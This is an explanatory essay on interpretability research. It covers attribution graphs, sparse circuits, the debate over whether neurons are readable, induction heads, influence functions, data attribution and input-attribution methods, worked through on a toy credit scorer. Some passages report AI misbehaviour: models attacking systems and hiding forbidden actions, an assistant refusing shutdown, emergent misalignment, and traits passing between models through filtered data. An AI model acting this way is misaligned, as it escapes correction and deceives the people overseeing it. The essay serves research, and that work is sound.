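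In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied a version of this idea to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For one prompt at a time, they replaced the model's MLP neurons with transcoder features, added corrections for the features' errors, and kept attention as it was in the original run. They then drew an attribution graph, in which the points are active features and the lines show how much each feature contributed to others and to the output. Because the full graph was unreadable, they removed the weak lines and grouped features with similar meanings.

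In one of their examples, the researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for words that rhyme with "grab it", including "rabbit", were already active at the line break, before Claude had produced any of the second line. The graph linked these features both to the final word and to the words leading up to it. To check, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, and Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". They had expected Claude to choose words one at a time and look for a rhyme on reaching the end, according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*.

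The intervention makes this a good explanation of one couplet, but it does not give the algorithm Claude uses to write verse in general, let alone other text. Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. The corrections stand for computation that nobody has explained, and because the graphs take attention as given, they don't show why the model attended to one word and not another. Reading the graphs also takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

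### Training networks to have short circuits

All these methods try to untangle a network after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to keep the network from becoming tangled in the first place. They trained small language models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a person can follow them.

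Gao and colleagues gave the models simple tasks and deleted as much of each model as they could without spoiling its performance on the task. The part that remained was the circuit. These circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close quoted text in a program with the right mark, single or double. The circuit for it uses two neurons, five channels that carry numbers between layers, and two channels of one attention head. One neuron detects quotation marks, and the other tells single from double. The attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end, where the model outputs a matching mark. These steps form a full algorithm, read from the weights of a model that handles language of a sort.

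Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers could not keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves the tradeoff between ability and readability. But no company is going to pay a hundred times as much for a frontier model that people can read, so for now sparse models are more useful for research than as replacements for ordinary ones.

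### Are ordinary neurons readable after all?

In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the company Goodfire, argued that much of this effort was based on a mistake. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the neuron for cats and cars more simply, as a detector of V shapes. A cat's pointed face contains a V, as does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, as Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports, and that the V is what they have in common.

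Cammarata's better evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. The researchers who first studied the network could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata added later improvements to the architecture, kept the size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Those changes shouldn't have helped so much if lack of space had forced unrelated things together. Smaller versions didn't mix unrelated things either, but their neurons were coarser, such as one for all cars where a larger version had several for different kinds.

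For language models, the essay's numbers are striking, but they do not all measure the same thing:

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata's project at OpenAI, 2023 | Neurons in GPT-2 XL that were interpretable by its most generous measure | 1.7 per cent |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL | About 70 per cent |
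| Cammarata, 2026 | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B with "one main job" | About 90 per cent |

The GPT-2 XL estimate reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* is the fairer comparison with 2023 because the model is the same, though the tools and the standard have changed. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the essay as important work but warned against reading it as a jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent.

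The result depends heavily on the definitions of "pole" and "one main job". A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that responds to one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one job each. "One main job" also allows related offshoots. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another began by detecting the letters "iy", then took in "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation. In Qwen3-32B, about another 7 per cent of poles had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts and what one regards as a single thing, and thinks the exact figure matters less than why things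 share a neuron.

Neel Nanda, who led the addition study and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was not persuaded that much had changed. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Nanda found the work interesting but thought its definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose, and that several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic. The "iy" neuron shows why the definition matters. The neuron's history makes its response to "do it yourself" understandable in hindsight, but a person who knew only that it detected "iy" would not have predicted that response, and an explanation found only after a surprising case is of little use for anticipating one.

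Nanda's other objection, in the Hindustan Times report, is that people might understand part of what a neuron does with no guarantee that they understand all of it. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could, in combination with one for socks, be part of a plan to take over the world. The same problem appears on a small scale in the addition network, where no single neuron does addition. Among blunter critics, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put researchers' understanding of the inner workings of leading models at less than 0.01 per cent.

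Two other papers support the case for neurons in Cammarata's essay. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown in January that circuits made of plain MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features, which removes one reason for training the autoencoder. Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarise. In one mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each word, the researchers kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen parts of each layer, and the model's error rose by only 2.9 per cent.

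It is less clear whether sparsity of this kind makes large models easier to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many for each word, and someone trying to follow the computation has to examine all of them.

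In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output, whereas most earlier work had studied what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both a password-cracking tool and the Gospels, but in both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

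This figure doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90 per cent, because a neuron could add one concept on one occasion and an unrelated one on another without ever adding both at once. It does count against the practical worry that a neuron's contribution on a given occasion would be an unreadable mixture. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons picked out by their meaning usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

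Cammarata's critics and supporters could both be right about different things. There is now fairly good evidence that many neurons in language models have a describable role, and researchers can drop the assumption that they must train a second network before examining the first. Nanda and colleagues replaced most of the neurons in a network trained on addition with formulas, and the network performed as before. Nobody has yet done this for a language model. Describing each neuron would be a start, but researchers would still have to explain the interactions between neurons, which are far more numerous.

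### Two teams change their aim

Google DeepMind's team had given up on the full programme well before this dispute. Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, that over the past year they had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to working directly on problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI. They would choose problems where their skills gave them an advantage and judge their progress by experiment. They changed direction partly because they were disappointed with sparse autoencoders. Earlier in 2025 the team had reported that linear probes, which look for a single direction that separates two kinds of input, were better than sparse autoencoders at spotting harmful intent in users' requests. Sparse autoencoders were supposed to give a deeper understanding of the network, so they should have done at least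 as well as probes, which give very little.

Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team's main focus had historically been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved hard to get, while tools that turn activations into text are working better than expected.

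Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the old goal. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. Developers have relied on reading models' written reasoning to catch such behaviour, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Someone investigating such an incident needs to know what was happening inside the model when it acted, but often doesn't need to know the algorithm for everything else the model does.

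## How did training produce these parameters?

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network adds, but a network's weights don't record how they got their values. To explain that, we have to look at training, which repeats one small calculation many times. The bank's scorer is simple enough to do this calculation by hand.

### One training step

Gradient descent needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. A common choice is half the squared error, ½(score - target)². Each step then follows the rule

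new parameters = old parameters - η · gradient of the loss

The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The learning rate η is a small number that the engineer chooses.

Suppose the bank's records show that applicant A should have scored 1. With parameters (1, 1, -1), A scores 2, so the error is 1. A has an income score of 2 and a job score of 1, so A's score rises by 2 for each unit added to w1, and by 1 for each unit added to w2 or b. The gradient of A's score is therefore (2, 1, 1). Multiplying it by the error gives the gradient of the loss, which is also (2, 1, 1). With η = 0.1, the step subtracts (0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and the parameters become (0.8, 0.9, -1.1). A's score falls to 1.6 + 0.9 - 1.1 = 1.4.

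B's score changes as well, from 1 to 0.8 + 0.9 - 1.1 = 0.6, although B played no part in the step. The gradient of B's score is (1, 1, 1), and

change in B's score = -η · error on A · (A's gradient · B's gradient)

= -0.1 · 1 · (2·1 + 1·1 + 1·1) = -0.4

The bracket is an inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. It is large when two inputs rely on the same parameters in the same way. The applicant with 0.25 on both inputs has a gradient of zero, so A's step changes nothing for that applicant. The formula is exact for the scorer while A's and B's totals stay positive. In a deep network, the gradients change as the parameters move, so the formula is an approximation that works for small steps.

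The order of the steps also affects the final parameters, even when the records are the same. Suppose B's correct score is 1 and the bank trains once on each applicant. If it starts with A, the parameters end at (0.84, 0.94, -1.06). If it starts with B, the step on B changes nothing because B's score is already right, and the parameters end at (0.8, 0.9, -1.1).

In principle, an engineer who saved the starting parameters, the data order and the settings could list every update made in training a large network, but the list would be about as hard to use as a list of the weights. For example, a language model learns to translate through a vast number of updates, each of which also slightly changes many other abilities, and the list wouldn't show which updates translation depended on. Researchers have had more success with narrower questions, such as when an ability formed and which training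 examples it depended on.

### When an ability appears

The best-studied sudden change in language models during training is the formation of induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes these as attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". It depends on a head in an earlier layer, which attaches to each token (a word or piece of a word) information about the token before it. The induction head can then find the token that followed "Mrs" last time and copy it. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

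Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They studied in-context learning, which is the use of earlier text to predict later text, and measured it by how much better a model predicted the 500th token than the 50th. The advantage was less than 0.15 nats (a unit of information) until the models had read about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had jumped to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed. Induction heads formed in the same window. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "the Dursleys" when it recurred, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always preceded "Dursley" earlier in the text.

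Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because they share a cause, so the researchers also intervened. Models with one layer normally form no induction heads and learn little in context. When the researchers changed the attention mechanism so that a single layer could match on the previous token, one-layer models did learn in context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. Deleting the induction heads from small models made only of attention layers removed almost all their in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker because the researchers had no deletion experiments for them and sometimes only 15 checkpoints. They accept that a more general change, such as learning to combine layers, could have produced both the induction heads and the in-context learning.

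*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies why induction heads take as long as they do to form, using a modified transformer and a minimal task. It proves that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible parameters, and finds in experiments that only three of these dimensions account for the induction head. The time until the head emerges grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length makes it take about four times as long. This explains the timing, which the findings above do not, but only for a much simpler model than the ones Olsson and colleagues observed.

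### The learning coefficient

Olsson and colleagues could track induction heads because they already knew what an induction head does, and Nanda and colleagues needed to know the rotation algorithm to find the hidden phases of their network's training. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tried to detect such changes without knowing the mechanism in advance. They used the local learning coefficient, a quantity from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe.

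The coefficient measures how tightly the loss constrains the parameters. Start at a setting where the loss is at a local minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m-1)

Here c is a constant and m is a whole number. In simple cases m is 1 and the logarithm drops out. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby settings do almost equally well.

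If a model has one parameter w and its loss is w², the acceptable values run from -√ε to √ε, so V = 2ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, V = 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller divides the first volume by 100 and the second by 10.

The same thing can happen in the scorer. If every past borrower's income score equaled their job score, only the sum w1 + w2 would affect the loss, and the bank could raise one weight and lower the other by the same amount without changing the loss. Together, the two weights would then add 1/2 to λ instead of 1. Researchers therefore also treat λ as a measure of complexity, because it reflects how many parameters the model is really using.

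Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a network. Hoogland and colleagues instead let the parameters wander at random near each checkpoint, favouring settings with low loss, and measured how far the loss typically rose. They did this throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters, and marked a boundary between stages wherever the estimate levelled off. They then checked what else had changed:

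| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | To predict the next token from the current one alone |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common runs of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads, with a jump in in-context learning |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to interact in the second stage, before this was visible in the outputs or attention patterns. A smaller transformer, which learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input, also went through five stages. In two of them, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The ordinary loss curve would not have shown this decline.

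Singular learning theory offers a reason to expect sudden changes. In Bayesian statistics, given n examples, the favoured region of parameters is roughly the one with the smallest value of

n · loss + λ · log n

Suppose a simple region has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 1, and a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 3. The simple region is favored until there are about 1,460 examples, after which the complex one is favored. As the data grow, the same improvement in loss can outweigh a larger difference in complexity. The switch between regions is abrupt even though the data grow steadily.

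However, gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and Hoogland and colleagues present the connection as an analogy. In the example, λ rises at each switch, but in their language model it fell during the third stage, and they have no full theory of why. They also did not show that changes in λ cause changes in ability. The method is most useful for showing when in a training run a large change happened, but researchers still have to find out what changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) later adapted the method to individual attention heads, and *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) used it to follow small networks as they learned to sort.

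### Which examples mattered

To find out what a training example contributed, one could remove it, retrain the model and compare the two. Nobody can afford to do this for every example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a technique from statistics to machine learning that estimates the result without retraining. The influence of a training example z on the loss for a test example is

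influence = -∇L(test) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

- **∇L(z)** is the gradient of the loss on z. Giving z more weight pushes the parameters in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign.
- **H**, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, weakens the push in directions where the rest of the data resist it.
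- **∇L(test)** converts the resulting shift in the parameters into a change in the loss on the test example.

The formula gives the effect of adding a little weight to z. Multiplying the result by -1/n estimates the effect of removing z from n examples. Without H⁻¹, the formula would reduce to an inner product of two gradients, as in the step that changed B's score.

The estimate is easy to check on the scorer if the bank trains only the constant b. Suppose the bank has 100 past borrowers, all with positive totals, and the best value of b is -1. A's score is one point too high, so A's gradient is 1. H is also 1, so the formula estimates that removing A would raise b by 1/100, or 0.01. Retraining without A actually raises b by 1/99, or about 0.0101.

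Leaving out H⁻¹ can make harmful training examples look helpful. Koh and Liang trained a simple model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and looked at one test image of a 7. Without H⁻¹, every 7 in the training data appeared to help. Many of those 7s actually made the model less confident that the test image was a 7, because they looked unlike it. In a similar model for all ten digits, the effects predicted by the full formula closely matched those of retraining for the 500 most influential images.

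The mathematics assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss and that the loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. Deep networks satisfy neither condition, because engineers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum and very different parameters can be about equally good.

### Influence in a large language model

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. For the largest model, H would have had 52 billion rows and columns, so they approximated it layer by layer using EK-FAC.

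In one test, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said that it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training texts shared words with this answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but were about unrelated subjects such as bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks why its crew must leave, and the second was a story about a man close to death in a desert. Both share few words with the assistant's answer but have a similar theme.

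Grosse and colleagues found the same shift towards abstract similarity in programming, mathematics and translation between languages. Influence was spread over many texts, which counts against the idea that models typically repeat a handful of memorised passages. They concluded that the model's role-playing came from imitating similar behaviour in the training data rather than from sophisticated planning. They also found that a text had much influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. For example, a sentence that names Warsaw before Marie Curie would do little to help a model complete "Marie Curie was born in".

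The method can't show that the assistant refused because of Hal. The Hal passage is better evidence of what the finished model treats as similar than of what made it that way. Earlier research had found that influence functions poorly predict the results of actually retraining deep networks. According to Grosse and colleagues, influence functions instead approximate the result of nudging the finished model towards an example while keeping its parameters and its other outputs close to what they were. The researchers expected this to miss the formation of complex circuits, which Olsson and colleagues had observed. They also searched only a fraction of the training data and left out the effects of fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

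### Checking estimates against retraining

Researchers now score these methods by retraining after all, on models small enough to allow it. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score:

1. Remove a random set of training examples, such as 1 per cent of them.
2. Retrain the model and record its loss on a test example.
3. Compare this with the loss that the attribution method predicted.
4. Repeat for many random sets and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

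A score of 1 means the method ranks all the retrained models correctly, and 0 means its predictions are useless. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reported scores of about 0.25 for the best existing methods on an image classifier. On a fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, existing methods did no better than guessing. The paper's own method scored 0.96 and 0.97.

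MAGIC gives every training example a weight, normally 1, and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the final model's output. In the scorer's single training step, giving A's record a weight of v makes B's new score 1 - 0.4v. The derivative is -0.4, so the method predicts that removing A would raise B's score by 0.4, which is exactly right. When training has thousands of steps, each step changes the starting point of the next, so MAGIC works backwards through the entire run, passing the effect of each step to the one before it. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) had shown how to do this for models with up to 2 billion parameters.

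Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, also addresses the problem of order illustrated by the two applicants. Most attribution methods predict how a new model would behave on average if it were trained on different data. MAGIC keeps the starting parameters and data order fixed, so its predictions concern one particular model. It therefore comes closest to faithfully explaining why that model behaves as it does.

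It has three main limitations. Each prediction takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. The predictions become less accurate when one removes a large share of the data, such as 20 per cent. The training procedure also has to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, so engineers may have to alter it or leave the first few hundred steps out of the analysis. The language-model tests covered only fine-tuning, not the earlier training on the much larger body of text from which the models learned language.

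Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to reduce the computation needed to explain many predictions. One backward pass can handle a weighted mixture of predictions as easily as a single one, so they measured a few well-chosen mixtures and estimated the individual results from those. For 500 predictions by a language model with 92 million parameters, the exact method, MAGIC, needs 500 passes and scored 0.995. Their method scored 0.55 with 100 passes and 0.39 with 50. It beat the other shortcuts they tested, but accuracy close to MAGIC's still takes a lot of computation.

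Methods that take less compute may do worse than they need to. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When a single document stated each fact, a method called TRAK found the right document about 90 per cent of the time. When 50 documents stated each fact, it found fewer than 10 per cent of them. A simple keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

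Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. Language models usually train on -log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The gradient of this loss contains the factor 1 - p, which is close to zero for anything the model has learned well. The scorer has the same problem. Once A's score equals its target, the error is zero and A's record gets no credit, even if earlier steps on that record made the score right. Replacing the loss with -log[p/(1 - p)] removes the 1 - p factor.

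They also found that averaging over a whole document hid the few tokens that mattered. In one setting, plain inner products of gradients found 1 per cent of the right documents. The new loss raised this to 35 per cent, and combining it with only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 100 per cent. The new loss also helped on a separate set of real facts. When they removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model, its accuracy on those facts dropped by 8 per cent with TRAK's original ranking and by 40 per cent with the corrected one.

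*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues for judging attribution by a more practical test, whether it helps developers choose training data. It also warns that the examples that have influenced a model most so far may not be the best ones to train it on next. The test is a reasonable measure of usefulness, but a method could pass it without explaining much, and a correct account of past training might not improve the next dataset.

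### From training data to induction heads

Research on stages and research on data can also be combined. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated which training examples most influenced induction heads. They adapted the influence formula by replacing the test loss with a measure of how well a head does its job and counting only that head's parameters. They then retrained models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10 per cent of the data, delayed or held back the heads' formation. Repeating those examples made the heads form sooner, while removing or repeating the same number of random examples had almost no effect.

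The influential examples were mostly repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX, database rows and strings like "AczgAczgAczg", which fits a mechanism that copies earlier patterns. In-context learning rose and fell with the heads, which adds causal evidence to the coincidence in timing that Olsson and colleagues had reported.

But the heads eventually reached similar strength whether the researchers removed or repeated examples. They grew noticeably even when the researchers ignored a random 95 per cent of the examples. Repetitive text therefore better explains when induction heads appear than why they appear at all, since almost any large sample of text seems to contain enough repetition to produce them. Chen, Luo and Pan also traced influential examples for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but lacked the resources to retrain them, so the causal claim is untested at those sizes.

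### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues reported that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task. They fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws without warning the user. The models then gave harmful advice and said that AI should rule over people, in conversations unrelated to code. The broader change did not occur when users in the training data explained that they needed the flawed code for a security class.

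The gradient rule allows for this, since a step on one input can change the output for any other input that relies on the same parameters. But it doesn't explain why the models became malicious in general rather than just bad at programming. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers an explanation. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and found that a "toxic persona" feature had become more active. In ordinary text, this feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made a normal model misbehave, and turning it down made a misaligned model behave better.

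On this account, the model had already learned from its original training data to imitate such characters, and the insecure code made it do so more often. This fits the result with the security class, where the code gave no reason to think its author was malicious. A persona found in a model that is already misaligned may only reflect changes made by the fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore identifies the persona's directions before any misaligned version of the model exists, then intervenes on them to test whether they control the later misbehaviour, with random directions for comparison.

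A single toxic persona is probably too simple an explanation, though. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), between 16.67 and 35 per cent of the answers from fine-tuned models were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the training data. The researchers sorted by hand the features that had changed most, and found that the majority had no obvious connection with alignment. Among the rest, features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to get round a model's restrictions had become stronger in every model, while features for refusal, empathy, responding to a crisis and being an assistant had become weaker.

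The persona explanation is still more useful than a list of influential examples. Someone who read the insecure code could see that it was bad, but would have had little reason to expect that training on it would affect conversations about other subjects. Predicting that requires knowing what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

### Subliminal learning

Sometimes a person can't tell from reading the training data what trait a model will learn from it. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the rest. That copy became fond of owls too. Misalignment spread the same way. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting parameters, which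 suggests that the numbers didn't encode the trait in a form that any model could learn.

The scorer shows how this can happen. Suppose a teacher and a student both start at (1, 1, -1). The teacher takes the training step on A, which moves it to (0.8, 0.9, -1.1) and lowers its score for A from 2 to 1.4. The student then takes one training step on the teacher's score for B, which is 0.6. The student scores B at 1, so its error is 0.4, and with η = 0.1 its parameters become (0.96, 0.96, -1.04). Its score for A drops from 2 to 1.84, closer to the teacher's 1.4, although it received no information about A.

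A student that starts with different parameters from the teacher's can move away from the teacher. With parameters (1.2, 0, -0.8), it scores B at 0.4 and A at 1.6. Training it to score B at 0.6 raises its parameters and increases its score for A to 1.68, further from the teacher's 1.4. Cloud and colleagues generalized the first result by proving that if a student shares the teacher's starting parameters, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs never moves it away from the teacher, whatever the inputs.

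A gradient-based attribution method might correctly identify the lists of numbers as the source of the student's preference for owls. Reading those lists wouldn't show a person why, because the explanation depends on the student's starting parameters as well as on the data. Developers often train new models on text written by older ones, and removing everything objectionable from that text doesn't guarantee that the new model won't pick up the older model's traits. Developers also need to know which model wrote the text and whether the new model started from the same parameters.

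## Which inputs drove a single prediction?

Training explains how the scorer got its three numbers, but a borrower usually wants to know which of their own details affected their score, and by how much. An attribution is a list of numbers that divides one prediction among the inputs, much as influence functions divide credit among training examples.

Applicant A has an income score of 2 and a job score of 1, and the model gives A a 2. Well-known methods divide this result in different ways:

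| Method | What it measures | Income | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the score rises with a small increase in one input | 1 | 1 |
| Removal | How far the score falls when one input drops to zero | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | What each input adds as both grow together from zero | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| LIME | The weights of a simple formula that imitates the model around A | 5/3 | 2/3 |
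| Shapley values | What each input adds, averaged over the orders in which they could arrive | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values, compared with B | The same, starting from applicant B | 1 | 0 |

All of these rows are correct, because "How much did income count?" has several meanings and each method makes a different one precise. Every method except the gradient needs a baseline, a reference input to compare A with. Here the baseline is (0, 0) in every row but the last.

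### Nudging or removing one input

Near A, one more unit of income or of job raises the score by one, so the gradient is (1, 1). The gradient shows the effect of a small change, but not how the score got from 0 to 2. Engineers often multiply each gradient by the input's value, which gives 2 and 1 here. In *Lecture 18* of a university course, Hasegawa-Johnson counts an input as supporting a decision if this product has the same sign as the output, and as opposing it if the signs differ.

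Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that the gradient can also be zero for an input that clearly matters. If the bank capped scores at 1.5, a slightly higher or lower income would leave A's score at the cap, and A's gradient would be (0, 0).

Removing an input entirely avoids the need for small changes. Without income, A's total is 1 - 1 = 0, so the score falls by 2. Without the job score, A's total is 2 - 1 = 1, so the score falls by 1. The two falls add up to 3, although A's score is only 2, because each fall equals the input's full value and the constant -1 is not subtracted from either. Removal can also give an input too little credit. If a bank approved anyone with a steady income or a guarantor, an applicant with both would still be approved after losing either one, so both inputs would get zero.

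### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's own method moves in a straight line from the baseline x' to the actual input x and adds up the gradients on the way:

IG for input i = (xᵢ - x'ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x' + α(x - x')) dα

Here f is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. For A, the points on the line are (2α, α), with a total of 3α - 1. The score stays at zero until α reaches 1/3, after which both gradients are 1. The integral is therefore 2/3 for each input. Multiplying by A's values gives 4/3 for income and 2/3 for job, which add up to 2. With the cap at 1.5, the gradients would be zero again after α = 5/6, and the results would be 1 for income and 0.5 for job, whereas the plain gradient gives zero for both.

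In practice, a program approximates the integral with an average over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5 per cent of the correct total, and an engineer can check this each time. They also used attributions to find a design fault in a network that predicted whether molecules would be active against a protein. Several atoms received identical attributions despite having different neighbours, because the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms and bonds.

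### A simple formula around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs only the model's outputs:

1. Make altered copies of the input with random parts switched off, such as deleted words or greyed-out patches of an image.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Find the linear formula, with a limited number of terms, that minimises the weighted sum of (model's output - formula's output)².

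There are only four copies of A. The scorer gives 2 with both inputs on, 1 with income alone, and 0 with job alone or with neither. If a copy's weight halves for each input switched off, the best linear formula is -4/9, plus 5/3 if income is on, plus 2/3 if job is on. It gives A about 1.89 instead of 2, because no linear formula can match the bend in the scorer. If the copies had instead been small numerical changes to A's details, the fit would have been perfect, and the formula's weights on income and job would both have been 1, the same as the gradient.

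The explanation therefore depends on the choice of neighbourhood, and one weight per input may not be enough. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, describe someone who thinks a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. Hearing that it has three wings wouldn't change their mind, since it may have lost one, but hearing that it has two might make them think of a fly. To call it a spider, they would want eight legs and no wings. A single weight for wings can't describe all of these judgements. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a linear formula may misrepresent a model where its output curves sharply, and suggest reporting how well the formula fits.

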